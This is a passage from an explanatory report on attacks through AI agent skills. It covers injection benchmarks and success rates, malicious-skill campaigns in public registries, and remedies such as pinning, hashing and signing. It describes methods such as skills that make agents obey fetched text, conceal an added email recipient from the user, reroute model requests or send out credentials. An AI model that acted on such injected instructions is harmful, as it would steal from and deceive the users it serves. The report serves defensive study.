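| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General policy | 26.6% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Warning that names the attack | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Dynamic guardian | 12.9% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Static guardian | 7.2% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 52.5% | 88.0% |
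| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Dynamic guardian | 2.9% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Static guardian | 5.0% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | None | 12.2% | 72.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Dynamic guardian | 2.9% | 66.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Static guardian | 2.9% | 67.0% |

Sonnet followed almost a quarter of the injections even when a warning named the attack, and a smaller share with either guardian. It is unclear which guardian worked better with Sonnet, because the main results give the dynamic guardian a 12.9% attack success rate, while a separate breakdown of its sessions adds up to ten successful attacks out of 139, or 7.2%. Sonnet's undefended rate of 36.0% is well below the 51.8% that Schmotz and colleagues measured for contextual injections, which is another reason to compare rates only within a study.

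Guardians interfered little with useful work. Sonnet completed slightly more tasks with a guardian, while the other two models completed four to seven fewer per hundred, which could be partly due to chance. But the static guardian damaged some skills in ways that these tasks may not have exposed. It deleted all the supporting text files and tried to merge their contents into SKILL.md. The PowerPoint skill lost 58% of its text this way, and the Word skill lost 52%. About half of the rewritten skills still referred to files that no longer existed.

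The static guardian also left 17.6% of the injections in place. Fujinuma and colleagues found that the remaining injections read like normal operating instructions. The guardian had kept an attacker's upload address as a "backup endpoint" and a harmful script as a step to run after finishing the user's task. It checked each skill without being given the user's task, so it could not tell whether the upload belonged there. The dynamic guardian received the agent's question but not the user's task. It was weakest when the agent requested a skill's complete documentation at once.

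An instruction to fetch current settings or exchange rates from a website would probably survive for the same reason. A guardian could remove every outside address, but that would break any skill that needs live data. If the address returned harmless text during the cleaning, the guardian would find nothing harmful. The guardians in this study checked skill files, so they would not check text that an agent later fetched from the web.

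The researchers also tested whether rephrasing helps the attacker, by translating skills into Spanish and Japanese and having a language model search for other ways to present the same instructions. On 43 combinations chosen because the new phrasings worked well on them, the share of attacks that succeeded in at least one form rose from 55.8% to 81.4% without a guardian. With the static guardian the share was 39.5%, and with the dynamic one it was 18.6%. Testing a defence on only one phrasing can therefore greatly overstate how well it works.

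### Newer attacks on skills

Later studies point to higher success rates than the original SKILL-INJECT results. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes an attack called POISE, in which an agent repeatedly revises a skill based on the target's responses. POISE succeeded 89% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.2 on 25 SKILL-INJECT tasks. GPT-5.2 had carried out fewer than half of the unrevised injections, although the smaller set of tasks may account for some of the difference.

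*One Skill, Two Masters* (June 2026) used attacks that did not need to be revised for each target. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent also completed the user's task, and it allowed two attempts. On SKILL-INJECT's skills, the success rate was 62.6% for Google's Antigravity, 77.9% for Claude Code and over 85% for both Codex and DeepSeek Pro. The attacks changed the task completion rate by less than four percentage points, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have had no reason to suspect an attack. These figures are a better guide to what a capable attacker can achieve than SKILL-INJECT's original figures.

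A low rate of following harmful instructions can also be misleading. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested 879 attacks and found that when an agent seemed safe, it had often just not opened the file with the injection. It may still be harmed when a later task leads it to that file. Some attacks made a change in one session that caused damage in a later one, and agents refused these even less often. Defensive prompts did not reliably help.

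### Developers' figures for current models

The companies that build the models report far lower rates. Most of their published figures are for indirect prompt injection. The security firm Gray Swan runs an external benchmark of such attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the July results from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model:

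| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% with a single attempt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model succeeded in a separate test of browser agents across 129 scenarios. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls that newer model its most robust to date on the same external benchmark, which puts it ahead of Opus 5.

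In OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average and direct attacks about 0.05%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The 20.0% in the table is consistent with the 3.77% because it comes from a different set of problems and gives the attacker 15 attempts.

Independent results are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that 19.6% of indirect attacks succeeded on average across the models it covered. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano, which may have done best because it attempts less. A determined attacker may also find a weakness that a benchmark misses. Willison (2026) reported in August that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 that Rehberger says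 works 80% of the time.

The developers' figures replace older ones for indirect injection, such as those for Opus 4.8. They do not replace SKILL-INJECT's, because a model that can learn to distrust instructions in a web page is still supposed to follow a skill. The low rates are therefore reassuring mainly when a benign skill reads a page where a third party has planted instructions.

Even then, polling gives the attacker many attempts. An agent that checks a page every half hour reads 48 replies a day. If each reply contained a new attack with an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded in a day would be 1 − 0.998⁴⁸, or about 9%. The real chance is probably lower, because at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but the measured rate for Opus 5 was 2.0%.

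The figures are harder to apply to a skill like Moltbook's, because the skill itself tells the agent to obey the text it fetches.

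## What has been found in public skill registries?

In the tests described so far, researchers planted the injections. Attackers have also published malicious skills, and most of the well-documented ones install ordinary malware. Estimates of how common malicious skills are range from about 0.1% to 17% of the skills examined, mainly because the studies covered different skills and counted them differently. Skills that can reach the internet but show no sign of malice are far more common.

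### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first large campaign, ClawHavoc, came to light at the start of February 2026, when the security company Koi audited the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi found 341 malicious skills, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). ClawHavoc accounted for 335 of them.

The attackers disguised their skills as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube tools and Google Workspace integrations. Each skill's documentation listed something to install first under "Prerequisites". Mac users had to paste a script into Terminal. That script fetched a second script from the attackers' server, and the second script downloaded Atomic Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive containing a program that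 recorded their keystrokes.

Trend Micro, another security company, describes skills that led agents to present the fake requirement to their users, after which a dialog box asked for the user's password. The agents were relaying an attacker's message, but it was in the skill file, so they did not have to fetch it.

The few malicious skills outside the campaign worked differently. Some opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the user's machine. At least one, called rankaj, sent the agent's saved credentials to a web address.

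ClawHub was easy to flood because publishers needed only a GitHub account at least a week old. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes one account that published more than 300 infected skills. Those skills had almost 7,000 downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026). The number of victims is unclear because publishers can inflate download counts. ClawHub responded by scanning every skill with VirusTotal and blocking those it flagged as malicious.

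The campaign continued while researchers were counting its malicious skills. The security researcher Paul McCarty found 386 of them on ClawHub in the first days of February. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi (2026) had raised its own count of malicious ones to 824. Koi's additions included fake security scanners.

### What larger scans confirmed

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned the 3,984 skills that had appeared on ClawHub by 3 February, along with the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. Their scanner, which combined fixed rules with language-model judges, reported at least one critical problem in 534 ClawHub skills (13.4%) and in none of the 100 from skills.sh. They then checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious. They did not have time to check them all, so 76 is a minimum. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt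 injection, which can prepare an agent to accept code that a person would reject.

The headline of Snyk (2026), the company's blog post about the same research, gives 1,467 "malicious payloads". In the technical report, 1,467 is the number of skills with a security issue, and those issues include careless password handling. The headline figure is about 19 times the number of confirmed cases.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from SkillsMP and a smaller registry, skills.rest. They narrowed these down in three steps:

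1. They searched the skills for signs of known attacks, using pattern rules and a language model. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with a 60-second limit and fake access keys as bait. The monitoring tools recorded something suspicious for 762 of them.
3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 independently and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

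One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, changing the brand that each one impersonated. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them.

The true number was probably higher. The researchers reread 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% to be attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. At that rate, the test would have missed about 80 attacks. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds. These dormant triggers are weak evidence of attacks, although Liu and colleagues take them as further evidence of an undercount. If every skill with a dormant trigger were malicious, nearly all the candidates would be malicious, but most of the suspicious skills that the reviewers rejected were harmless tools such as credential managers.

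Etteib and colleagues looked for harmful instructions in the text of SKILL.md and did not analyse separate scripts. They ran a small language model on 134,934 skills and measured its attention, meaning how strongly it drew on each passage. They then used a larger model to judge the five passages in each skill with the most attention. For comparison, they also ran the larger model on every skill in full.

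Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. Of these, 49 were barely disguised, some with words such as "stealer" in the title, and 82 were disguised as useful tools. The reviewers classed another 80 as offensive security tools and 27 as false alarms, and they could not agree on the remaining 121. Of the malicious skills, 83 came from LobeHub and 48 from ClawHub. None of the 2,512 skills from skills.sh were confirmed as malicious. The count of 131 is probably low, because the five-passage method caught only 52% of the altered skills in a laboratory test with planted injections.

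The largest count comes from the security company ESET. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that ESET analysed about 900,000 skills for its threat report on the first half of 2026, and flagged around 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 (about one in 300) as directly malicious.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, gathered 703 malicious skills to test scanners on real attacks. They began with published reports, searched ClawHub and its mirrors for the named skills and for others from the same accounts, and recovered deleted skills from version histories. Two researchers checked every skill. Of the 703 skills, 607 (86%) used a fake prerequisite, as ClawHavoc did, and two accounts had published 569 (81%). The collection cannot show how common malicious skills are, because Guo and colleagues searched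 only for skills linked to known attacks.

### Why the counts differ

The table leaves out the 703 skills because there is no matching total of skills examined. It includes a sample by Pandey and colleagues, with its design described below.

| Source | Skills examined | Counted as malicious | Share | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News, on Koi's first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Company audit |
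| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% | Company audit |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 206 | 3.3% | Model's verdict, human review unfinished |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Partial check by hand |
| Expert Insights, on ESET | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | about 0.3% | Company analysis |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Test run, then review by hand |
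| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% | Review of flagged skills by hand |

The highest shares come from ClawHub in early February 2026, when the registry was so small that 300 skills from one account would have made up a tenth of it. In the same period, Bitdefender Labs found malicious payloads in an even higher share, about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. These figures describe a registry during an attack, so they are a poor guide to the chance that a skill installed later is malicious. Etteib and colleagues collected 30,228 skills from ClawHub after it had grown well beyond its mid-February size and started blocking malware, and they confirmed 0.16% of them as malicious.

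Copies also inflate the counts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted a malicious skill again each time someone republished it under a new name or account. When Yang and colleagues removed exact copies from the 703 skills in MalSkillBench, only 193 remained. Their method compared file paths and contents, so it did not merge skills that differed by a few words. It kept all 157 of Liu and colleagues' skills, even though 85 came from one template. Counting copies helps measure users' exposure, because each copy is another chance to install the malware, but it adds little information about attackers' methods.

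The studies also define "malicious" differently. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, offensive security tools, which are made for breaking into computers, were about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat. Such tools can be dangerous without being designed to harm the person who installs them, and Etteib and colleagues put them in a separate class.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the definition matters by relabelling two of the collections by hand. They labelled a skill malicious only if its author had designed it to compromise the user. They labelled it suspicious if they could not determine the author's intent, risky if it was well meant but could cause damage, and benign otherwise.

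| Collection | Skills relabelled | Malicious | Benign | Risky or suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 157 | 95 (61%) | 34 | 28 |
| MalSkillBench, without exact copies | 193 | 148 (77%) | 19 | 26 |

Liu and colleagues also required signs of deliberate abuse, so a difference in definitions alone may not explain why the second team rejected two fifths of their cases. Liu's team cites the removal of all 157 skills as independent confirmation, but this is weak evidence, since a registry has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have reported. But they also watched the skills run, which can expose behaviour that is hard to see in the files.

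With the stricter labels, the share of malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' collection falls to 0.10%, the same as Etteib and colleagues found in different registries. Because both methods missed attacks, the match may be a coincidence, and 0.10% is better read as a minimum for large registries than as an estimate.

### The TrojanPony campaign

Attackers were still using skills to spread malware in late 2026. On 27 November, AIR Security described a campaign called TrojanPony that dates back to at least July, according to IT之家's *专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The attackers copied popular Claude Code skills, such as ponytail and agents-council, and advertised the copies as enhanced versions. The copies still did what the originals did, so users had little reason to suspect them.

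The malware targeted Windows 10 and 11. It used a legitimate, digitally signed update program to load malicious code, then created an exception in Microsoft Defender, the built-in antivirus. Finally, it installed MopsStealer, a trojan that survives a restart and can download tools for stealing passwords.

By 26 November AIR Security had counted 487 affected code repositories, but 413 of them were surviving forks of the malicious skills, which are copies of a repository under other accounts. Another 51 were connected with a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, 20 belonged to legitimate developers whose repositories the attackers had compromised, and three were for fraudulent AI desktop applications. The number of distinct malicious skills must therefore be much lower than 487.

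Popularity and audits offered little protection. Five of the repositories had collected 2,482 GitHub stars, a number the researchers suspect the attackers inflated. On 26 November, skills.sh still listed one of the skills, with three passed security audits. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that in a separate campaign on the same registry, attackers cloned skills and only later added code to steal credentials.

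### How many skills can fetch and send data

Most of the studies above looked for malicious skills, but Pandey and colleagues also measured what skills could do regardless of their authors' intentions. They examined 6,309 listings from SkillsMP and ClawHub between 28 July and 25 August 2026. A language model read every file in each skill and listed the capabilities it found evidence for.

The researchers chose listings by popularity, leaving out the most popular skills and the unused ones. They ran all but three in a sandbox, whether or not the skills looked suspicious. Liu and colleagues had run only skills that already matched a known attack pattern, so their test could not show what ordinary skills do.

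| Capability found in the skill's files | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | about 50% |
| Network access | 31% |
| Access to credentials | 13% |
| Both credentials and network access | 6.3% (397 listings) |
| The lethal trifecta | 10.0% (628 listings) |

The lethal trifecta is more common than the pairing of credentials with network access, probably because the private data it requires can be ordinary documents and messages as well as credentials.

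These figures describe opportunities for data theft. Pandey and colleagues classified outbound activity as attempted exfiltration in only three sandbox runs. A single session exercises only a small part of what a skill can do, so this result does not show that the other skills were safe. The percentages apply only to the sample, in which one publisher accounted for 266 listings.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured two narrower behaviours closer to fetching and relaying: taking in third-party content, such as web pages or forum posts, and depending on a remote URL that could control the agent while the skill runs.

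| Skills examined | Take in third-party content | Depend on a remote URL that could steer the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most used on skills.sh | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| All on ClawHub | 17.7% | 2.9% |
| 76 confirmed malicious | 54% | 21% |

Of the malicious skills, 21% (only 16 skills) depended on such a URL, about seven times the rate among ClawHub skills in general (2.9%, or about 115 skills). But so few skills were malicious that this dependence alone is a poor sign that a skill is malicious.

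Counts of these two behaviours don't directly measure how many skills follow remote instructions. The remote URL category includes skills that fetch instructions, such as Moltbook's heartbeat, but also skills that download a script or a configuration file. The share of ClawHub skills that fetched instructions was therefore probably below 2.9%, unless the scanner missed many of them.

### Installers and relays among the known cases

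Nearly every malware installer fetches something. Typically, the skill fetches a program once and has the user or agent run it, and the malware then operates without the agent. A fetch-and-relay instruction instead has the agent pass on a reply or send out the user's data. Three of the studies give enough detail to compare the two.

| Collection | Skills | Download and run code | Steal or send out data |
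|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 703 | 616 (88%) | 51 (7%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 157 | 118 (75%) | 90 (57%) |
| Etteib and colleagues, hidden cases only | 82 | 34 (41%) | 39 (48%) |

Guo et al. and Etteib et al. assigned each skill to one main category. Liu et al. counted every technique in a skill, so the same skill can appear in both Liu et al. columns.

Installers dominate the first two collections partly because a few publishers made so many of them. In Liu and colleagues' data, the publisher with the brand template made at least 83 of the 118 skills that ran downloaded code. At most 35 of the 72 skills from other publishers did so. Copies have a similar effect on the 703 skills from MalSkillBench, 86% of which used a fake prerequisite. Only 193 of the 703 are distinct. Since 96 of the 703 did not use a fake prerequisite, at least 97 of the distinct skills (50%) did.

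In Etteib and colleagues' collection, skills that sent out data slightly outnumbered installers. This may be because the researchers looked for harmful instructions in SKILL.md, and because ClawHub was already blocking known malware.

Most of these data-stealing skills only send data out. One skill, which offered to prepare a project for deployment, had the agent gather every file likely to contain a password or access key and upload them to "team shared storage" without asking the user. Four others intercepted every message the user sent to the agent. Liu and colleagues found an email skill that contained instructions to add a hidden recipient to messages and not mention it to the user. They also found a skill called Hooks Automation, which sent the results of the agent's tools to outside servers using Claude Code's hooks, which run commands automatically at set points in a session.

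A few skills let an outsider keep influencing the agent. Plan Refine, also from Liu and colleagues' collection, redirected all of the agent's Claude requests through the attacker's server and substituted a different model, so the attacker could read every prompt and choose the responses. A skill called project-init, which Guo and colleagues describe, added a hook that downloaded and ran the attacker's code at the start of every session, even if the user never called the skill again. This resembles polling, except that the computer runs the reply as code, so the model does not have to follow it as text.

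Cases where the agent itself takes orders from a remote server are even rarer. Etteib and colleagues' collection contains at most three. Guo and colleagues found that 12 of 703 skills targeted the agent's goals, identity or instructions, but these mostly carried the hostile text in their own files.

Fetching outside instructions seems to be much more common in skills that show no sign of malice. In the category "untrusted external instructions", Pandey and colleagues classed seven findings as evidence of malicious intent and 202 as evidence of risky capabilities.

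## How can a skill turn harmful after it has passed review?

An agent may run a skill months after a reviewer checked it, and the review does not cover anything that changed in between. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program confirms that a file is safe, someone swaps the file, and the program opens the new one. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls the pattern "checked once, trusted forever". Skills fit it because the agent's software checks a package's signature at installation and relies on that result for every later run.

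A skill can change in two ways after review. A package update changes the skill's own files, so anyone who installs or updates it afterwards gets different instructions. A link swap changes what a URL in the skill returns without changing the files. Moltbook's skill allowed both, since the site's operator could replace the installed files or edit the remote checklist. A defender can detect a package update by comparing the old files with the new ones, but that comparison won't reveal a link swap.

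### A package update: the Paperclip clones on skills.sh

The skills.sh campaign in which attackers cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials relied on package updates. Zenity Labs, in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, reconstructed it from repository histories and archived copies of the registry's pages:

- **2 July 2026:** The attacker registered a domain and a GitHub organisation that imitated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. They copied Paperclip's public source code, including its skills.
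- **5 July:** The copied skills appeared on skills.sh, one of them with 2,264 installs. Their files were still identical to the originals.
- **6 July:** The attacker added malicious code to the server program in the same repository but left the skills alone.
- **11 July:** The attacker put an altered setup guide in seven places in the repository. It told agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. That day the skills were eighth on the registry's trending list, with about 46,600 installs across six skills.
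- **30 July:** The attacker added code that started the malware automatically when someone installed the cloned Paperclip software.
- **2 August:** Vercel, which owns skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

The downloaded program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, access keys and configuration files, and sent what it found to the attacker. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. The harmful command was in the setup guide, which an agent would open only to install or start Paperclip. Several skills in the family referred the agent to another skill that used this guide, so they could lead to the malware without containing the command.

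By August the family's install counters totaled more than 1.7 million. Vercel counts installs rather than people, and many of the skills referred to one another, so Zenity could not estimate the number of victims. Anyone who installed a skill before 11 July got clean setup instructions and kept them until they updated. Those early installs still helped the attacker by making the skills look popular to later users. The attacker may also have inflated the counters, since a three-day-old clone already had over 2,000 installs.

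The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned harmful. The PyPI packages contained the password-stealing code, which scanners are built to find, whereas the setup guide contained only an instruction to fetch it. But more people also watch PyPI, so the difference in speed can't be attributed to the format alone.

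TechRadar reports that Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names reserved, apparently for future attacks. An empty package would pass any review of its contents.

### A link swap: AIR's design skill

In June 2026 the security company AIR showed that an attacker does not have to change the skill at all. Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR published the experiment on 22 June as *The Story of Skills*. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, compared their account with the traces it left on GitHub. The skill, called brand-landingpage, offered to interview users about their brand and build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. The experiment had four stages:

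1. AIR submitted the skill to a collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 GitHub stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared under the collection's star count.
2. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
3. The skill told the agent to consult the Stitch documentation before doing anything else, treat it as "ground truth", install any missing software and avoid bothering the user with the details. The link used a domain that AIR owned, and at first it led to Google's genuine documentation.
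4. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same instructions for new software that changes often. Only the domain was wrong, and a reviewer would have to know where Google hosts Stitch to notice that.

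Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, passed the skill, according to The Hacker News (2026). These scanners examine the files an author submits, which did not include the linked page. A scanner that followed the link before the swap would have found Google's real documentation.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed this and that AIR was launching a skill marketplace. AIR counted agents by the email addresses it received, so the figure should cover only agents that ran the script. It does not give a success rate, because the number of agents that had the skill but refused or never opened the page is missing. The method works regardless of the true number. Hoppe found the skill file still in the collection on 23 September, three months after AIR had explained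 the trick.

### How much of a skill is outside its folder

The security company PromptArmor analysed 1,046,413 skills and found that 52.1% include an external package or URL. This is a loose upper bound on the share open to a link swap, because some of the URLs are only references for human readers.

Of the 6,309 listings that Pandey and colleagues studied, 2,871 declare at least one dependency, meaning other software that the skill needs. Of those, 2,830 (99%) have at least one dependency that is not pinned to an exact version. If a skill tells the agent to install a library without naming a version, the agent usually gets the newest release. Like the content behind a link, that code can change after review while the skill's files stay the same.

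In 75 of the listings, a dependency pointed to a host that someone else could take over. A takeover can happen when a domain registration lapses and a stranger buys the name. The skill's author has no part in such an attack and may not know about it. Pandey and colleagues checked only that each dependency existed, so a lookalike package registered by an attacker would have counted as present.

In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mapped dependencies on a much larger scale. They downloaded 1,434,046 skills that SkillsMP listed on 6 June 2026 and built a tool that finds dependencies in a skill's header, prose and scripts. On 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, the tool found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were real.

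| Property of the skill | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Depends directly on an external service | 22.25% |
| Depends directly on a software package | 15.48% |
| Depends directly on another skill | 8.92% |
| Has at least one of these dependencies | 36.60% |
| States its own version number | 20.12% |
| Has a header field that could list dependencies | 1.40% |

A reviewer therefore usually has to work out a skill's dependencies from its text, and four in five of the skills do not state their version. Names don't reliably identify a skill either, because 58.73% of the skills share a name with at least one other, usually one with different contents.

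Skills acquire most packages indirectly, by reusing other skills. These indirect links account for 71.87% of the links to packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 73.33% of those to packages on PyPI. In the most extreme case, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 listed three other skills and no packages, but brought in 1,754 packages through those skills. But the median skill with dependencies had only half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones.

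The JavaScript library axios, compromised in an earlier supply-chain attack, shows why indirect dependencies matter. Jia and colleagues found 3,413 skills that depended on it, 98% of them only indirectly. The installation commands they inspected did not name a version. Someone who read only the top-level skill would usually have had no reason to check for the compromised release, though not all of these skills necessarily installed it.

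### Testing the remedies

Most of the proposed remedies deal with package updates. Fewer work against a link swap.

| Remedy | After a package update | After a link swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning the skill's version | Keeps the new files out | No effect |
| Content hash | Reveals any changed file, if the software checks it | Works only if the linked content should never change |
| Signature | Reveals changes by anyone without the author's key | No effect unless the remote content is signed too |
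| Self-contained package | Keeps the new files out until the user replaces the copy | Removes the problem if a fixed copy is good enough |
| Repeated scanning | Can catch harmful new files | Usually misses it, because the files are the same |
| Removal from the registry | Stops new installs but leaves old copies | Stops new installs but leaves old copies |

### Version pinning

Pinning, which fixes a skill or dependency to one exact version, is optional in GitHub's command-line tool for skills. According to the manual page *gh skill install*, a user who names no version gets the latest tagged release, or the current state of the repository's main branch if there is no release. The user can instead pin the skill to a tag (a version label) or a commit (a recorded state of the repository).

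Changing a commit's contents changes its identifier, but a repository's owner can normally move a tag to different files. GitHub (2026) therefore also offers immutable releases, which even administrators cannot alter once published.

A user who had pinned the Paperclip skills to the 5 July commit would have kept the clean setup guide. But someone who pinned them on 12 July would have kept the malicious one, so the protection depends on how well the pinned version was checked. Pinning also keeps out security fixes until the user chooses a new version. Pinning would not have helped against AIR, because the pinned skill would still have sent the agent to the same address.

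If a skill pins its dependencies to exact versions, such as a specific version of axios, a compromised later release does not affect it. Jia and colleagues recommend that skill authors keep a lockfile, which records the exact version and source of everything the skill reuses. This works for packages because registries store them as numbered versions, but a web page or live service usually has no old version to request.

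An agent may also run a different version of a skill from the one selected. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an OpenClaw security update in which the software selected the patched version of a skill, but a saved reference still ran the old one. The document the user had asked for was correct, but the old version also put version-control files into a published archive where they did not belong.

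Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents can deal with such problems themselves. They gave 14 models 60 tasks each, involving replaced files, revoked permissions, outdated versions and similar faults, and let the agents inspect and reload their skills. Two versions of GPT-5.6 completed 96.7% of the tasks without causing the planned harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 56.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 10.0%, mostly because Gemini seldom finished the task. In 103 of the 840 runs, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's goal. The best models' results are encouraging, but the 60 tasks came from only 12 templates, and the agents could consult approval and version records that an ordinary skill folder lacks.

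### Content hashes

A content hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing a single character changes the hash, so anyone who recorded the hash of a reviewed skill can tell whether they still have the same files. GitHub's tool stores a hash for each installed skill and compares it with the online copy when the user checks for updates.

A hash protects users only if the software recomputes it. Zhang and colleagues installed 77 skills and then replaced their stored files. The replacements caused harm when the software used them, but a hash check excluded them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes stricter rules. A loaded skill could not change during a session without a person's approval. The software would log the old and new hashes after any change, and someone would have to verify the new version before the next session.

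Hashes can also help a reviewer find the part of an update that needs attention. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) suggests hashing each component of a skill and starting the new review with the components that differ from the approved version. The reviewer would still have to test how the changed components work with the rest, because a new instruction can change what an old script is used for. In the Paperclip clones, this method would have directed the reviewer to the altered setup guide.

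But a hash shows only that content is the same, and some content has to change. Suppose the travel-expenses skill described earlier includes a file of currency codes and fetches the day's exchange rate from a website:

| | At review | On the next day | What a hash check does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled file of codes | EUR, GBP, USD | EUR, GBP, USD | Accepts the file, and would reject any alteration |
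| Reply from the rate service, honest | 1.08 | 1.09 | Rejects a correct reply |
| Reply from the rate service, hostile | 1.08 | 1.09, plus an instruction to upload receipts | Rejects it, just as it rejects the honest reply |

A check that accepted only the reviewed reply would leave the user with the first day's rate forever, but if the check allowed the reply to change, the hash could not distinguish the honest reply from the hostile one. The skill could instead accept only a single number within a plausible range, which would block the added instruction but not a false rate of 1.12.

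AIR's page falls between these cases because documentation changes less often than an exchange rate. A registry could record the page's hash at review and stop the skill if the page changed. This would have caught AIR's swap, but it would also stop harmless skills whenever someone fixed a typo on a linked page. The registry would have to record the hash itself, since a dishonest author would leave it out.

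### Signatures

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file, whereas a hash doesn't show who changed it. If an intruder broke into an honest author's repository but did not have the signing key, the altered skill would fail the signature check. Signatures can therefore help against attacks like TrojanPony, in which the attackers compromised 20 legitimate developers' repositories.

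Signing would have helped less against the Paperclip clones, because the attacker owned the account from the start and could have signed both the clean skills and the harmful ones. Only users who knew which key the real Paperclip used could have recognized the clones by their signatures. AIR could also have signed its skill, and the signature would have stayed valid after the swap because the files had not changed.

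A signature can also come from a reviewer. Pandey and colleagues propose that a registry or independent assessor sign a profile of what a skill can do, tied to the version they inspected. Users could then confirm who made the assessment and whether it applies to their copy. Pandey and colleagues have not built such a system, and they caution that a signature would not show that the assessor found everything the skill can do.

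### Self-contained packages

An author can avoid a link swap by putting the linked material into the skill's folder. If brand-landingpage had included its documentation, AIR would have had to change the package to alter the instructions, and a hash would have revealed the change. Agents following the documentation would still have installed software from outside the package, so the author would have had to include or pin that software too.

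*@skills* (2026), a proposed protocol for sharing skills, builds on this choice and rejects pinning altogether. Users can either follow a skill, which lets its provider change it at any time, or save a copy and take responsibility for it. A two-line file records the copy's source and revision. The copy changes only when the user saves the skill again. If the user has edited the copy, the software leaves it unchanged and lists the options.

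Saving a copy of a skill protects against a later package update, much as pinning a version does. Following a skill leaves the user fully exposed to changes made after review, as do skills that MCP servers supply directly to Claude. The protocol makes users choose between saving and following, so they at least know which they have. But if a saved skill contains a live link, the user still depends on whatever that link returns.

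Copying a skill also has drawbacks. The copy does not receive fixes, and Jia and colleagues cite complaints that copied skills lose the record of their source and version, which makes them hard to update. More than a fifth of the skills in their collection depend on an external service, such as a search engine or a company's issue tracker, which cannot be copied.

### Repeated scanning

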